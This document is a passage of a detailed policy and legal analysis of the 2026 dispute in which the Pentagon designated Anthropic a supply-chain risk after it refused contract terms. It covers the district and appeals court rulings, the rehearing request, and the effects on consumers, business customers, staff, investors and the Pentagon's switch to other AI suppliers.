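Both definitions also require that the conduct could interfere with how the technology works. An example shows their main difference. Suppose an American company openly sells the Pentagon translation software that won't translate threats of torture. The company is hiding nothing and is not an adversary in any ordinary sense, so Section 3252 probably doesn't apply. But the company has deliberately designed its product not to do something a user might ask for. If "manipulate" just means controlling how a product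 works, Section 4713 could apply.

Neither statute lets the secretary bar defence contractors from doing unrelated business with a designated supplier. An exclusion covers certain government contracts and the subcontracts under them, but not, for example, an aircraft maker's use of Claude to answer emails from airlines.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March, because the statutes left it no choice.

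### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Five months later, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial because she found the important facts were undisputed.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have.

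The government argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation were not protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic was discussing how far the government should be able to use advanced AI, which is a matter of public concern. She relied heavily on what officials had written as evidence of motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and Michael's memorandum repeatedly cited the company's conduct in the press.

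The government's best defence was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin gave several reasons for rejecting this:

- The Department had accepted the same limits for two years, praised Claude, and given Anthropic a high security clearance.
- Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news.
- Officials announced the punishment the day after Amodei's public refusal, while Michael was still negotiating with him in private.
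- Government lawyers said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, so signing the clause would not have removed the risk.

The lawyers' argument about secret changes weakens the government's case the most. A refusal to sign a contract doesn't explain why officials would have become afraid of tampering. The timing of the announcement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hegseth had already set 27 February as his deadline, and the punishment might well have come that day even if Amodei had refused in a private email.

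At the hearing in July, government counsel would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. Lin wrote that earlier decisions had settled the question.

She also found a violation of the Fifth Amendment, which normally requires the government to give notice and a hearing before it takes away legal rights. The designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and removed its right to compete for government work, but the company learned the factual basis for it only after suing. Earlier notice might have helped, because Anthropic could have corrected the mistaken belief, on which Michael's assessment depended, that it could interfere with Claude during an operation.

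On this point Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on its list of Chinese military companies. The appeals court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before listing it. Lin saw no good reason to give an American company less protection.

The designation also failed to meet the requirements of Section 3252 itself. In Lin's view, the statute is about covert acts such as hacking, and a supplier does not become an adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". She also found serious procedural mistakes. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and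 why they would not work, but the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees did not discuss any.

Lin concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext. Michael's memorandum containing the factual case for the designation was finished one business day after Hegseth announced the decision.

In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, government lawyers did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. They conceded that no statute authorized it and argued that he could not have meant it literally. At the July hearing, a government lawyer told Judge Lin that the secretary had no authority beyond the purchasing decisions the statute covers (Parloff, 2026). Lin called the order a "secondary boycott" and held it unlawful. Hegseth had never withdrawn it, and she noted that the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by denying contracts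 to companies that ignored it.

Lin permanently blocked the government from carrying out these measures. She also ruled that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully when they dropped Claude on Trump's orders. But she rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had no power to give such an order. A president who told agencies to switch AI suppliers for ordinary reasons might therefore be acting lawfully. Her ruling also leaves the Department free to end its contracts with Anthropic, as long as it does so lawfully.

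### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The appeals court had been less sympathetic from the beginning. When it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation on 8 April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war.

At the 19 May hearing, Judge Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, however, asked Anthropic's lawyer whether there was any evidence that the company was a bad actor, and told him the designation was "just a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

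The final decision followed the same lines. Katsas wrote the opinion upholding the designation, Rao joined him, and Henderson dissented. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

Anthropic argued that Section 4713 was about hostile conduct, because it mentions sabotage and malicious functions. Katsas held that "manipulate" does not imply a bad motive. On his reading, the statute concerns what a supplier does to its product, whatever the reason, so Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a favourable account of the decision on a conservative site, quotes Katsas as having "no reason to doubt" that the company did this "with noble intentions".

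The wording of Section 4713 gives Katsas some support, because its list also includes extracting data, which a supplier might do for harmless reasons. But his reading covers very many products. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, including the companies that accepted the Pentagon's clause. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives two examples from ordinary software: a company that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and a developer that can send out updates. If so many suppliers fit the definition, their main protection is the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure would work.

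**Milder measures.** The court did not apply that requirement strictly. Anthropic said the Pentagon could have ended its contracts in the ordinary way, without calling the company a threat. Katsas replied that an ordinary termination would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much if the Pentagon had given the same security reasons. He also doubted that the harm was serious, since investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion. He allowed the Pentagon to make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

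The argument for a clean break is stronger, because cancelling the Department's own contracts might not have removed Claude from its contractors' work. The argument about reputation is less convincing, because an agency can cancel a contract for its own convenience without publicly accusing the supplier of anything.

Section 4713 requires notice before a designation unless an urgent national-security interest justifies delaying it. Hegseth claimed such an interest and notified Anthropic afterwards. According to Mondaq, the court found that the Department had not followed the required procedure but treated this as harmless error. The rehearing petition quotes the court as reasoning that an earlier chance to respond "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The court also held that prompt notice and a later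 opportunity to object satisfied the Fifth Amendment.

Awkwardly, this reasoning makes an official's failure to listen matter less the more determined he is. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from Hegseth's determination, writing that Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more. Later events partly support the majority. After Anthropic refuted the claim that it could interfere with a running model, the government defended the designation on other grounds.

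The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety was protected speech but found that this speech had not caused the designation. Anthropic had campaigned for years without punishment, and the Pentagon kept seeking a deal after Amodei published his views. The judges concluded that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

Katsas ended by warning that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation, and an unrestricted one might invent targets and attack them. He wrote that the president and the secretary of war must "determine how best to balance the competing risks". This is close to Michael's argument that elected officials should decide, but the court went further than that argument required. The Pentagon could have made the choice for itself by buying another model, but the designation also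 imposed that choice on its contractors.

Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" should have a meaning similar to the words around it. It would then cover a supplier that secretly tampers with a product or deceives its customer, but not one that openly enforces known restrictions. She warned that contractors would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk. She did not believe Congress had intended this. Her reading gives the references to sabotage and malice a purpose, whereas under the majority's reading almost any sabotage would already count as manipulation.

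### Where the rulings agree and conflict

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| May the Department choose another supplier? | Yes | Yes |
| Did Anthropic act with malice? | No evidence of it | No, and the statute doesn't require it |
| Did Anthropic meet the legal definition? | No, under Section 3252 | Yes, under Section 4713 |
| Why did the Department designate the company? | Mainly because of its public criticism | Because it refused a contract term |
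| Was notice afterwards enough? | No | Yes |
| Did the procedural mistakes matter? | Yes | No |

The different results on the definition are compatible. Katsas accepted that Section 3252 implies hostile intent by referring to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system. He also accepted that Lin had reasonably found no such intent.

The courts' disagreement about motive is harder to explain, because it doesn't depend on the wording of the statutes. Both courts had Michael's memorandum and much of the same history. Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's post on X, which contain the angriest language, and this may partly explain the difference. But she also found that the formal Section 3252 designation was retaliation. Hegseth signed it at the same time as the designation the D.C. Circuit upheld, so one of the courts has probably misread the evidence.

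Lin's account explains more of the government's conduct, including why the announcement was so public and insulting, and why Hegseth tried to stop contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which would not have made Claude any safer for the military. The majority's best evidence is that the Pentagon tolerated Anthropic's campaigning for years and acted only after the company refused the clause. The government may have had both motives. If so, the case depends on whether it would have designated a company that refused quietly. Lin required the government to prove that it would have, and she was not persuaded.

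For other suppliers, though, the D.C. Circuit's decision matters more. Only that court hears challenges to Section 4713 designations, so its reading applies nationwide unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Other courts do not have to follow Lin, who is a single trial judge. The government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it, because a secretary who wants to exclude a supplier can now use Section 4713 alone and avoid the tighter definition.

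The surviving designation is still much narrower than the ban Hegseth announced. Once contracting officials have applied the order to a contract, the contractor must keep Claude out of its work for the Department, but it may use Claude for unrelated business. The boundary can be unclear, as with payroll software that runs on Claude and pays engineers who work on a missile. National Law Review expects some contractors to avoid the problem by dropping Anthropic completely, in which case a lawful order would have the same effect as the unlawful boycott.

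### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argued that the judges had let Hegseth skip the required notice, ignored strong evidence of retaliation, and departed from the court's earlier decisions on due process. The company warned that American businesses would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

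A week later, Leon Panetta, who ran both the CIA and the Pentagon under President Barack Obama, joined other former officials and a group of Catholic theologians in supporting the request. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported their claim that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

According to Foretek, the government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance. This is hard to accept because a ruling that ordinary safety training can make a supplier a security risk affects every company that sells AI to the government. The court had also never had to apply the definition to a supplier like this one.

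Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied too much on a dictionary, and that Congress's discussions show it had different threats in mind. The legislative history favours Anthropic, but judges who put the text of a law first may give it little weight.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. That is a small sample, and it shows only that the court is willing to reverse such rulings. By early December the court did not appear to have decided whether to take the case. If it refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear it.

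### Refusing in private and refusing in public

If the Pentagon sends another AI company the same clause and the company declines in a private email, the Pentagon may buy from a competitor and cancel any contract it has with the company. As the law stands, it may also be able to exclude the company under Section 4713, if the secretary makes the required findings. Neither good faith nor openness about its limits would protect the company.

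If the company also explains its refusal in a newspaper, it faces the same measures and probably angrier officials. But it has a better chance of proving retaliation than a company that objects only in private, because it can point to its public speech and to whatever officials say in response. Lin counted Anthropic's private objections as protected speech too.

| Government response | After a private refusal | After a public refusal |
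|---|---|---|
| Buying elsewhere or cancelling a contract | Generally lawful | Generally lawful, unless the aim is to punish speech |
| Excluding the company under Section 4713 | Lawful for now, with the required findings | The same, if the refusal and not the speech is the reason |
| Excluding it under Section 3252 | Unlawful on Lin's reading without a real risk of sabotage | The same, and also unlawful if it is retaliation |
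| Banning contractors from unrelated business with it | No statute allows it | The same, and strong evidence of retaliation |
| Compelling it to supply a changed product | Untested | Untested |

The protection for public refusal also depends partly on officials carelessly revealing their motives. Much of Lin's evidence came from Hegseth's insults and from open complaints about the press in a memorandum. A more disciplined secretary could designate a company for the same reasons but write only about contract terms and reliability, leaving a court much less evidence of those reasons.

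Staying quiet may still be safer for a company, even though it weakens a later lawsuit. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a designation only after the dispute reached the news, and a company that keeps its objections private might never receive such a threat. The public would then be less likely to learn what the government had asked for.

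## How refusing or agreeing affects customers, staff and investors

Customers, employees and investors can also judge a company that refuses in public. Claude gained users quickly after Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, but some business customers worried about being associated with the company. In November, investors bought Anthropic's shares in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. Anthropic was already growing very fast before the dispute, so it is hard to say how much of this the refusal caused.

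### Consumers

Claude became the top free app on Apple's US App Store on Saturday 28 February, the day after Trump's order and OpenAI's announcement. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and that they passed ChatGPT's for the first time on 2 March (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*).

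Lee also found that US removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to about four times the previous day's number. That could still be a small share of users. If one in 1,000 had removed the app on Friday, about four in 1,000 would have done so on Saturday. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but were then only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the fall was probably ordinary variation. US visits to its website were down more, by 17% from a week earlier.

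Another data firm, Apptopia, publishes each app's share of daily US users among the seven leading chatbot apps. The figures below come from its monthly briefs, beginning with Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) for March and continuing with those for April and May:

| Month in 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT | Google's Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% | About 25% |
| February | Nearly 4% | 42% | About 25% |
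| March | 10% | 38.7% | About 25% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% | About 25% |

ChatGPT's share fell about three percentage points in March, the first full month after OpenAI's deal, but it had also fallen about three points in February. Fortune (2026) reported that it had dropped from 69.1% over the year to January, or about two points a month. The deal therefore did not clearly speed up the existing decline. ChatGPT's total downloads rose 8% in March, but because March is longer than February, its average daily downloads fell about 2%, while Gemini's fell about 3%.

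Downloads of Grok fell 13% in March, just after xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. But downloads of Microsoft's Copilot, which was not part of the February talks, fell 17%, so these figures do not suggest that consumers punished xAI for agreeing.

Claude's gains lasted at least into the summer. Apptopia's June brief put Claude's share at roughly 17% and found that ChatGPT's daily US users had fallen 12% since the start of the year. But most people who took up Claude seem to have kept using ChatGPT. In January, 58.3% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, and that percentage later rose. Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. In its September brief, ChatGPT was still first in the US and Meta AI was second.

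The timing is less clear in spending data. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) reported that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, citing research firm Indagari's analysis of card payments by about 28 million US consumers. New subscriptions grew fastest from late January through February, so the surge began weeks before the refusal. In June, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported only 75% growth in paying consumers since January. The two figures may measure different things, or some early subscribers may have left.

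### What else happened in February

Claude ranked 124th on Apple's chart on 28 January, according to Sensor Tower. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 5 February. A few days later it ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Claude had ranked 42nd before those advertisements, according to Fortune (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told EMARKETER (*Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*) that the app had been in the top ten nearly every day since 8 February. Lee's figures put it more than 20 places below the top on 22 February, which seems to conflict with the spokesperson's claim. On either account, Claude made most of its climb before Amodei's public refusal.

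Some people who left ChatGPT in February may have been angry about losing a model, not about the Pentagon. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT that month with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which studied the "Keep4o" movement of users who wanted the model back. Anthropic had also added a feature to Claude for importing a user's history from another chatbot, which made switching easier.

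Trump's attack also gave Anthropic enormous publicity, and some people probably downloaded Claude out of curiosity. Gemini's US downloads rose 9% over the same two days, compared with a recent average of 2% a day, although Google was not part of the story.

In its March brief, Apptopia attributed Claude's success mainly to better products and advertising campaigns that encourage people to install the app. But it didn't yet have figures for March, when Claude's daily users rose 167%. Tom Grant, its head of research, then called the change "a step function, not a trend line". The dispute probably did increase downloads in the last days of February, because the jumps matched its timing. It is unclear how much of the growth in March and April it explains.

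A sound test would compare people who differed in their exposure to the dispute but were otherwise similar. Researchers with card data could follow the same customers from December to June and compare regions where the story received heavy coverage with similar regions where it did not. New models and features reached both groups at the same time, so the dispute would be a more likely cause of any difference in switching. The Super Bowl advertisements would still complicate the comparison if they had worked better in some regions.

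Researchers could run a cleaner test by experiment, offering people a choice between two chatbots with the same price and quality and telling a randomly chosen half that one of the makers had refused military terms. They would then need to check whether people actually switched subscriptions, since it is easy to say in a survey that you prefer the principled company.

### Boycotts and public opinion

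QuitGPT, a group boycotting ChatGPT, claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, according to WrittenlyHub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT*. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that the group's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers and that a critical Reddit post received 30,000 upvotes. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% in a day, by Lee's count.

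People choose whether to join a boycott or write a review, so these counts don't measure what most Americans think. They are also small compared with ChatGPT's audience. The app had roughly 1.1 billion monthly users worldwide at the end of May, according to a Particle News summary of a Sensor Tower report. Even if all 1.5 million boycotters had left for good, the app would have lost about 0.14% of its monthly users.

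A poll of a representative sample would be better evidence, but its result could depend heavily on the question. Consider two possible versions:

- Should the military be able to use AI to monitor Americans on a large scale without a warrant?
- Should a private company be able to restrict how the military uses a product it has bought?

Someone could easily answer no to both questions. A newspaper could report the first answer as support for Anthropic and the second as support for Hegseth. A useful poll would ask the same people both questions, and whether they had already heard of the dispute. It should also separate adults in general from people who pay for AI, because a company's customers may approve of its decision even if most of the public doesn't.

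### Business customers

Businesses with government contracts worried that using Claude could put those contracts at risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that defence contractors began reviewing how much they relied on Anthropic, and that many looked for ways to stop using it. Anthropic said that more than one hundred business customers had contacted it expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", but it did not say how many of them left.

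In the clearest individual case, a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration. That work has nothing to do with weapons, so the damage spread beyond the Pentagon's own suppliers. Trade associations for government contractors also told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said some of their members had to rebuild products that included Claude.

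Anthropic described the cost differently to different audiences:

| Audience | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| Customers, 5 March | The "vast majority" of them are unaffected |
| Judge Lin | If the full restrictions stood, it would lose "50–100 percent" of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Department |
| Judge Lin | Its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars" |
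| Investors, October | Contracts with government agencies provide under 1% of revenue, but "material revenue losses" are possible |

These statements can all be true. Amodei's 5 March statement was about the number of customers, most of whom do no work for the Department. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* took the figure of under 1% from the prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares. That figure covers sales to agencies but not to their contractors. Still, Anthropic had reasons both to reassure its customers and to show a judge serious harm. The large estimates are also the company's own, and they assume that Hegseth's whole ban took effect, although Lin blocked most of it.

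In March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported an even larger estimate from unnamed insiders, who thought that staying on the blacklist would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. Their identities and method are unknown, so the figure is best treated as a guess.

Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion.

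This proves that the company survived the dispute comfortably, but the dispute may still have cost it money. Suppose Anthropic lost $3 billion in sales by the end of September. Without the dispute, revenue for those nine months would have been about $36 billion instead of $33 billion, and nobody could detect the loss from the growth alone.

Researchers could estimate the loss by comparing companies that held defence contracts on 27 February with similar companies that didn't. Both groups heard the same news and could buy the same models, so if spending on Claude grew much more slowly among the defence contractors, the designation would be the likely reason. This comparison would measure the effect of the government's punishment rather than customers' opinion of the refusal, since a contractor might admire Anthropic and still drop Claude.

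### Staff

More than 600 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in support of Anthropic's position, according to WrittenlyHub. Both companies signed with the Pentagon anyway. The signatories were a small minority of staff, since Google's parent company alone has well over 100,000 employees, though far fewer of them build its AI models.

A separate group of 38 employees from major AI companies filed a brief in Anthropic's case. They told Judge Lin that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology and how it could cause a catastrophe. Their brief was about the government punishing Anthropic, so it is not good evidence that all 38 would have set the same two limits as the company.

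A few people went further and resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, left in March, saying that the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and autonomous weapons. At Google, Alex Turner and a director left in June, and Sofia Liguori followed in October. Four departures are few for companies this large, but they include only people who explained themselves publicly. Others may have left quietly or turned down job offers.

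AI companies have reason to care about even small losses of staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That average suggests how much a company might pay to keep a good researcher, though it isn't the amount the company would lose if one person resigned.

Employees who favour military work are harder to count because they have no need to sign open letters supporting what management is already doing. The best evidence would be the companies' own records of resignations and rejected job offers before and after each decision, including where people went next. Those records would also show whether Anthropic's refusal attracted recruits or drove some away. Even if staff are unhappy about a contract, they may have no power to stop it.

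### Investors

In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Customers might delay buying, decide not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned that it could be harmed by taking political and social positions or by failing to take them. Lawyers tend to list every plausible danger in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders cannot later claim they were not warned. Investors cannot tell from such warnings how likely or how expensive the damage is.

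In June the Commerce Department also imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for all customers until the Department lifted the restrictions. Even if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's clause, customers would have had reason in June to worry about the government interrupting their service.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gave investors another reason for caution, because its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock less for this reason. The Pentagon dispute had already shown that the company might put its purpose ahead of a sale.

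Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below $83 within a week but were about 45% above that price by 4 December, according to Fortune.

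These buyers knew about the designation and the appeals court's decision to uphold it, so they evidently did not think it would ruin the company. They might have paid more without the designation, or they might have liked a company that keeps its word to customers. The share price alone is not enough to tell which, and it swung far too much in two weeks for anyone to infer what investors thought of the Pentagon dispute.

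Anthropic was a private company in February, so it had no daily share price to show the market's first reaction. The appeals court's decision on whether to rehear the case would be a better chance to measure investors' reaction. If the decision came as a surprise, analysts could compare the change in Anthropic's share price that day with the change for other technology companies. The comparison would roughly indicate how much investors think the designation costs, but not what they think of the refusal.

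### How much a safety reputation is worth

Some people believe that trust is a safety-focused company's most valuable asset, and that a single concession on a red line could destroy it. Others think that buyers choose whichever model works best for the price, and that hardly any of them care about such concessions.

Google's experience supports the second view. Human-rights groups condemned it for dropping its weapons pledge, yet Gemini's share of US chatbot app use grew from 14.7% in January 2025 to 25.2% a year later, according to figures Fortune reported. People may have expected less of Google, which is known much more for search and phones than for caution about AI.

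*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) offers a little direct evidence on why people choose Claude. The 45 Claude users in its survey gave high ratings to Claude's suitability for work tasks, the quality of its answers, and recommendations from other people. The sample is too small to settle much, and people who recommend Claude may do so partly because of Anthropic's reputation. Mowshowitz likewise attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to complaints about its models and the strength of OpenAI's models, and his explanation did not rely on the Pentagon dispute.

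Business buyers may also mean something different by safety. A bank wants a model that protects its customers' data and does not invent figures. It may value Anthropic's reputation for care without having an opinion about drones. Anthropic's refusal to relax its guardrails gives a defence contractor reason to worry about losing access to its models.

OpenAI also presents itself as safety-focused, so its deal is the closest test of the claim that one concession destroys a reputation. Its reputation suffered for a few days, but ChatGPT kept the great majority of its users. Altman later called the deal's timing "opportunistic and sloppy", and within three days OpenAI had negotiated additional limits on surveillance. The customer backlash may have helped to change the contract, although it hardly reduced the company's sales.

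Anthropic would probably have suffered more than OpenAI if it had given in, because it had told the public exactly which two limits it would keep. Its earlier concessions in the talks drew no visible reaction from consumers, but few of them could have known about those concessions. This suggests that a company's reputation depends on the promises people have heard of. The claim that breaking one of its public promises would have ruined Anthropic is plausible but untested.

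Both views can be partly right, because a small minority of buyers can matter a lot to a small company. In January, ChatGPT had about 30 times as many daily US app users as Claude. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had started using Claude as well, Claude's audience would have grown by about 30%, with little effect on ChatGPT. By April, ChatGPT was only about three times as large, so the same 1% would have added about 3%. Anthropic could therefore expect far less growth from a second public refusal, and it would have more to lose because it had many more business customers.

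## Whether refusal changes what governments can do, and where it leaves the company

When a company refuses a government's demand, the government can ask its competitors instead. A refusal may therefore achieve very little if one of them has a good enough product and is willing to sell it.

### The chance that another supplier agrees

Suppose that n suppliers have adequate models and each independently accepts the demand with probability p. All of them refuse with probability (1 − p)^n, so the government finds at least one willing supplier with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Axios reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". If each had a 50% chance of accepting, the Pentagon would have a 94% chance of finding a supplier. If each had a 20% chance, the Pentagon would still have a 59% chance.

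| Suppliers the government can ask | Chance of finding one if p = 0.5 | Chance of finding one if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 49% |
| 4 | 94% | 59% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 83% |

The row for three suppliers applies to a company in Anthropic's position. If the company accepts, the Pentagon is certain to get what it wants. If it refuses, the Pentagon has to ask the other three, so refusing stops the Pentagon about one time in eight when competitors are fairly willing and about half the time when they are reluctant.

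AI companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. When one refuses, a competitor can take the business. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. In March, Google expanded its Pentagon work to let about three million Pentagon staff build their own AI agents for unclassified tasks, according to The Hans India's *Google Expands Pentagon AI Partnership Amid Anthropic Dispute*.

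Punishment also pushes companies towards accepting. Suppose Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic raised each of the other three companies' chance of accepting from 0.2 to 0.5. The Pentagon's chance of finding a supplier would rise from 49% to 88%, and that increase might be worth more to the Pentagon than Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". An unnamed source in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) said that senior defence officials had been frustrated with the company for some time and welcomed a public fight. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national-security officials warned the appeals court in October that companies cannot keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the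 Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. But xAI had agreed before Hegseth punished anyone, so punishment cannot explain every acceptance.

Shared public terms make it harder for the Pentagon to find a supplier, because a company can refuse more easily if it expects its competitors to refuse too. Suppose that half the time four companies keep to shared terms and each accepts with probability 0.2, and half the time they do not and each accepts with probability 0.8. Each company's average chance of accepting is still 0.5, but the Pentagon finds a supplier only 79% of the time, compared with 94% when the companies decide independently. A joint refusal seemed possible for a few days in February, when Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter of support. Both companies then signed separate agreements with their own written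 limits, which a simple yes-or-no model omits.

### Seven months to replace Claude

The formula also assumes that the government can switch suppliers immediately. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, on top of existing software and only in certain places.

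Anthropic's technology was not easy to remove from military systems. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets, contained prompts and workflows built with it. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to a source quoted by Reuters in CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products. In early June, the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

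Adding models took time even for unclassified work. The Pentagon had planned to offer four companies' models on GenAI.mil, its site for all staff, but for more than eight months the site had only Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Accounts of the final months conflict. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But when the Department announced in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, several people told the BBC that it had been using Claude until the week before, including for operations against Iran. The sources described Claude as built into Maven, according to the BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar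 las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. One said Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools throughout the dispute, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*.

Michael had a reason to make the switch look easy. The BBC's sources were anonymous and included contractors and former officials who may have known only part of what happened. The two accounts could both be true if Palantir had moved Maven's main functions to other models while some units kept using Claude. Either way, the switch took the Pentagon about seven months, and it missed its own end-of-August deadline.

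The delay may not have harmed the military much, because it kept using Claude in the meantime. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the change had no operational impact, though he was talking about his own company's product. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. He was comparing new models with one the Pentagon was phasing out, so his account is weak evidence of which company's best model is better.

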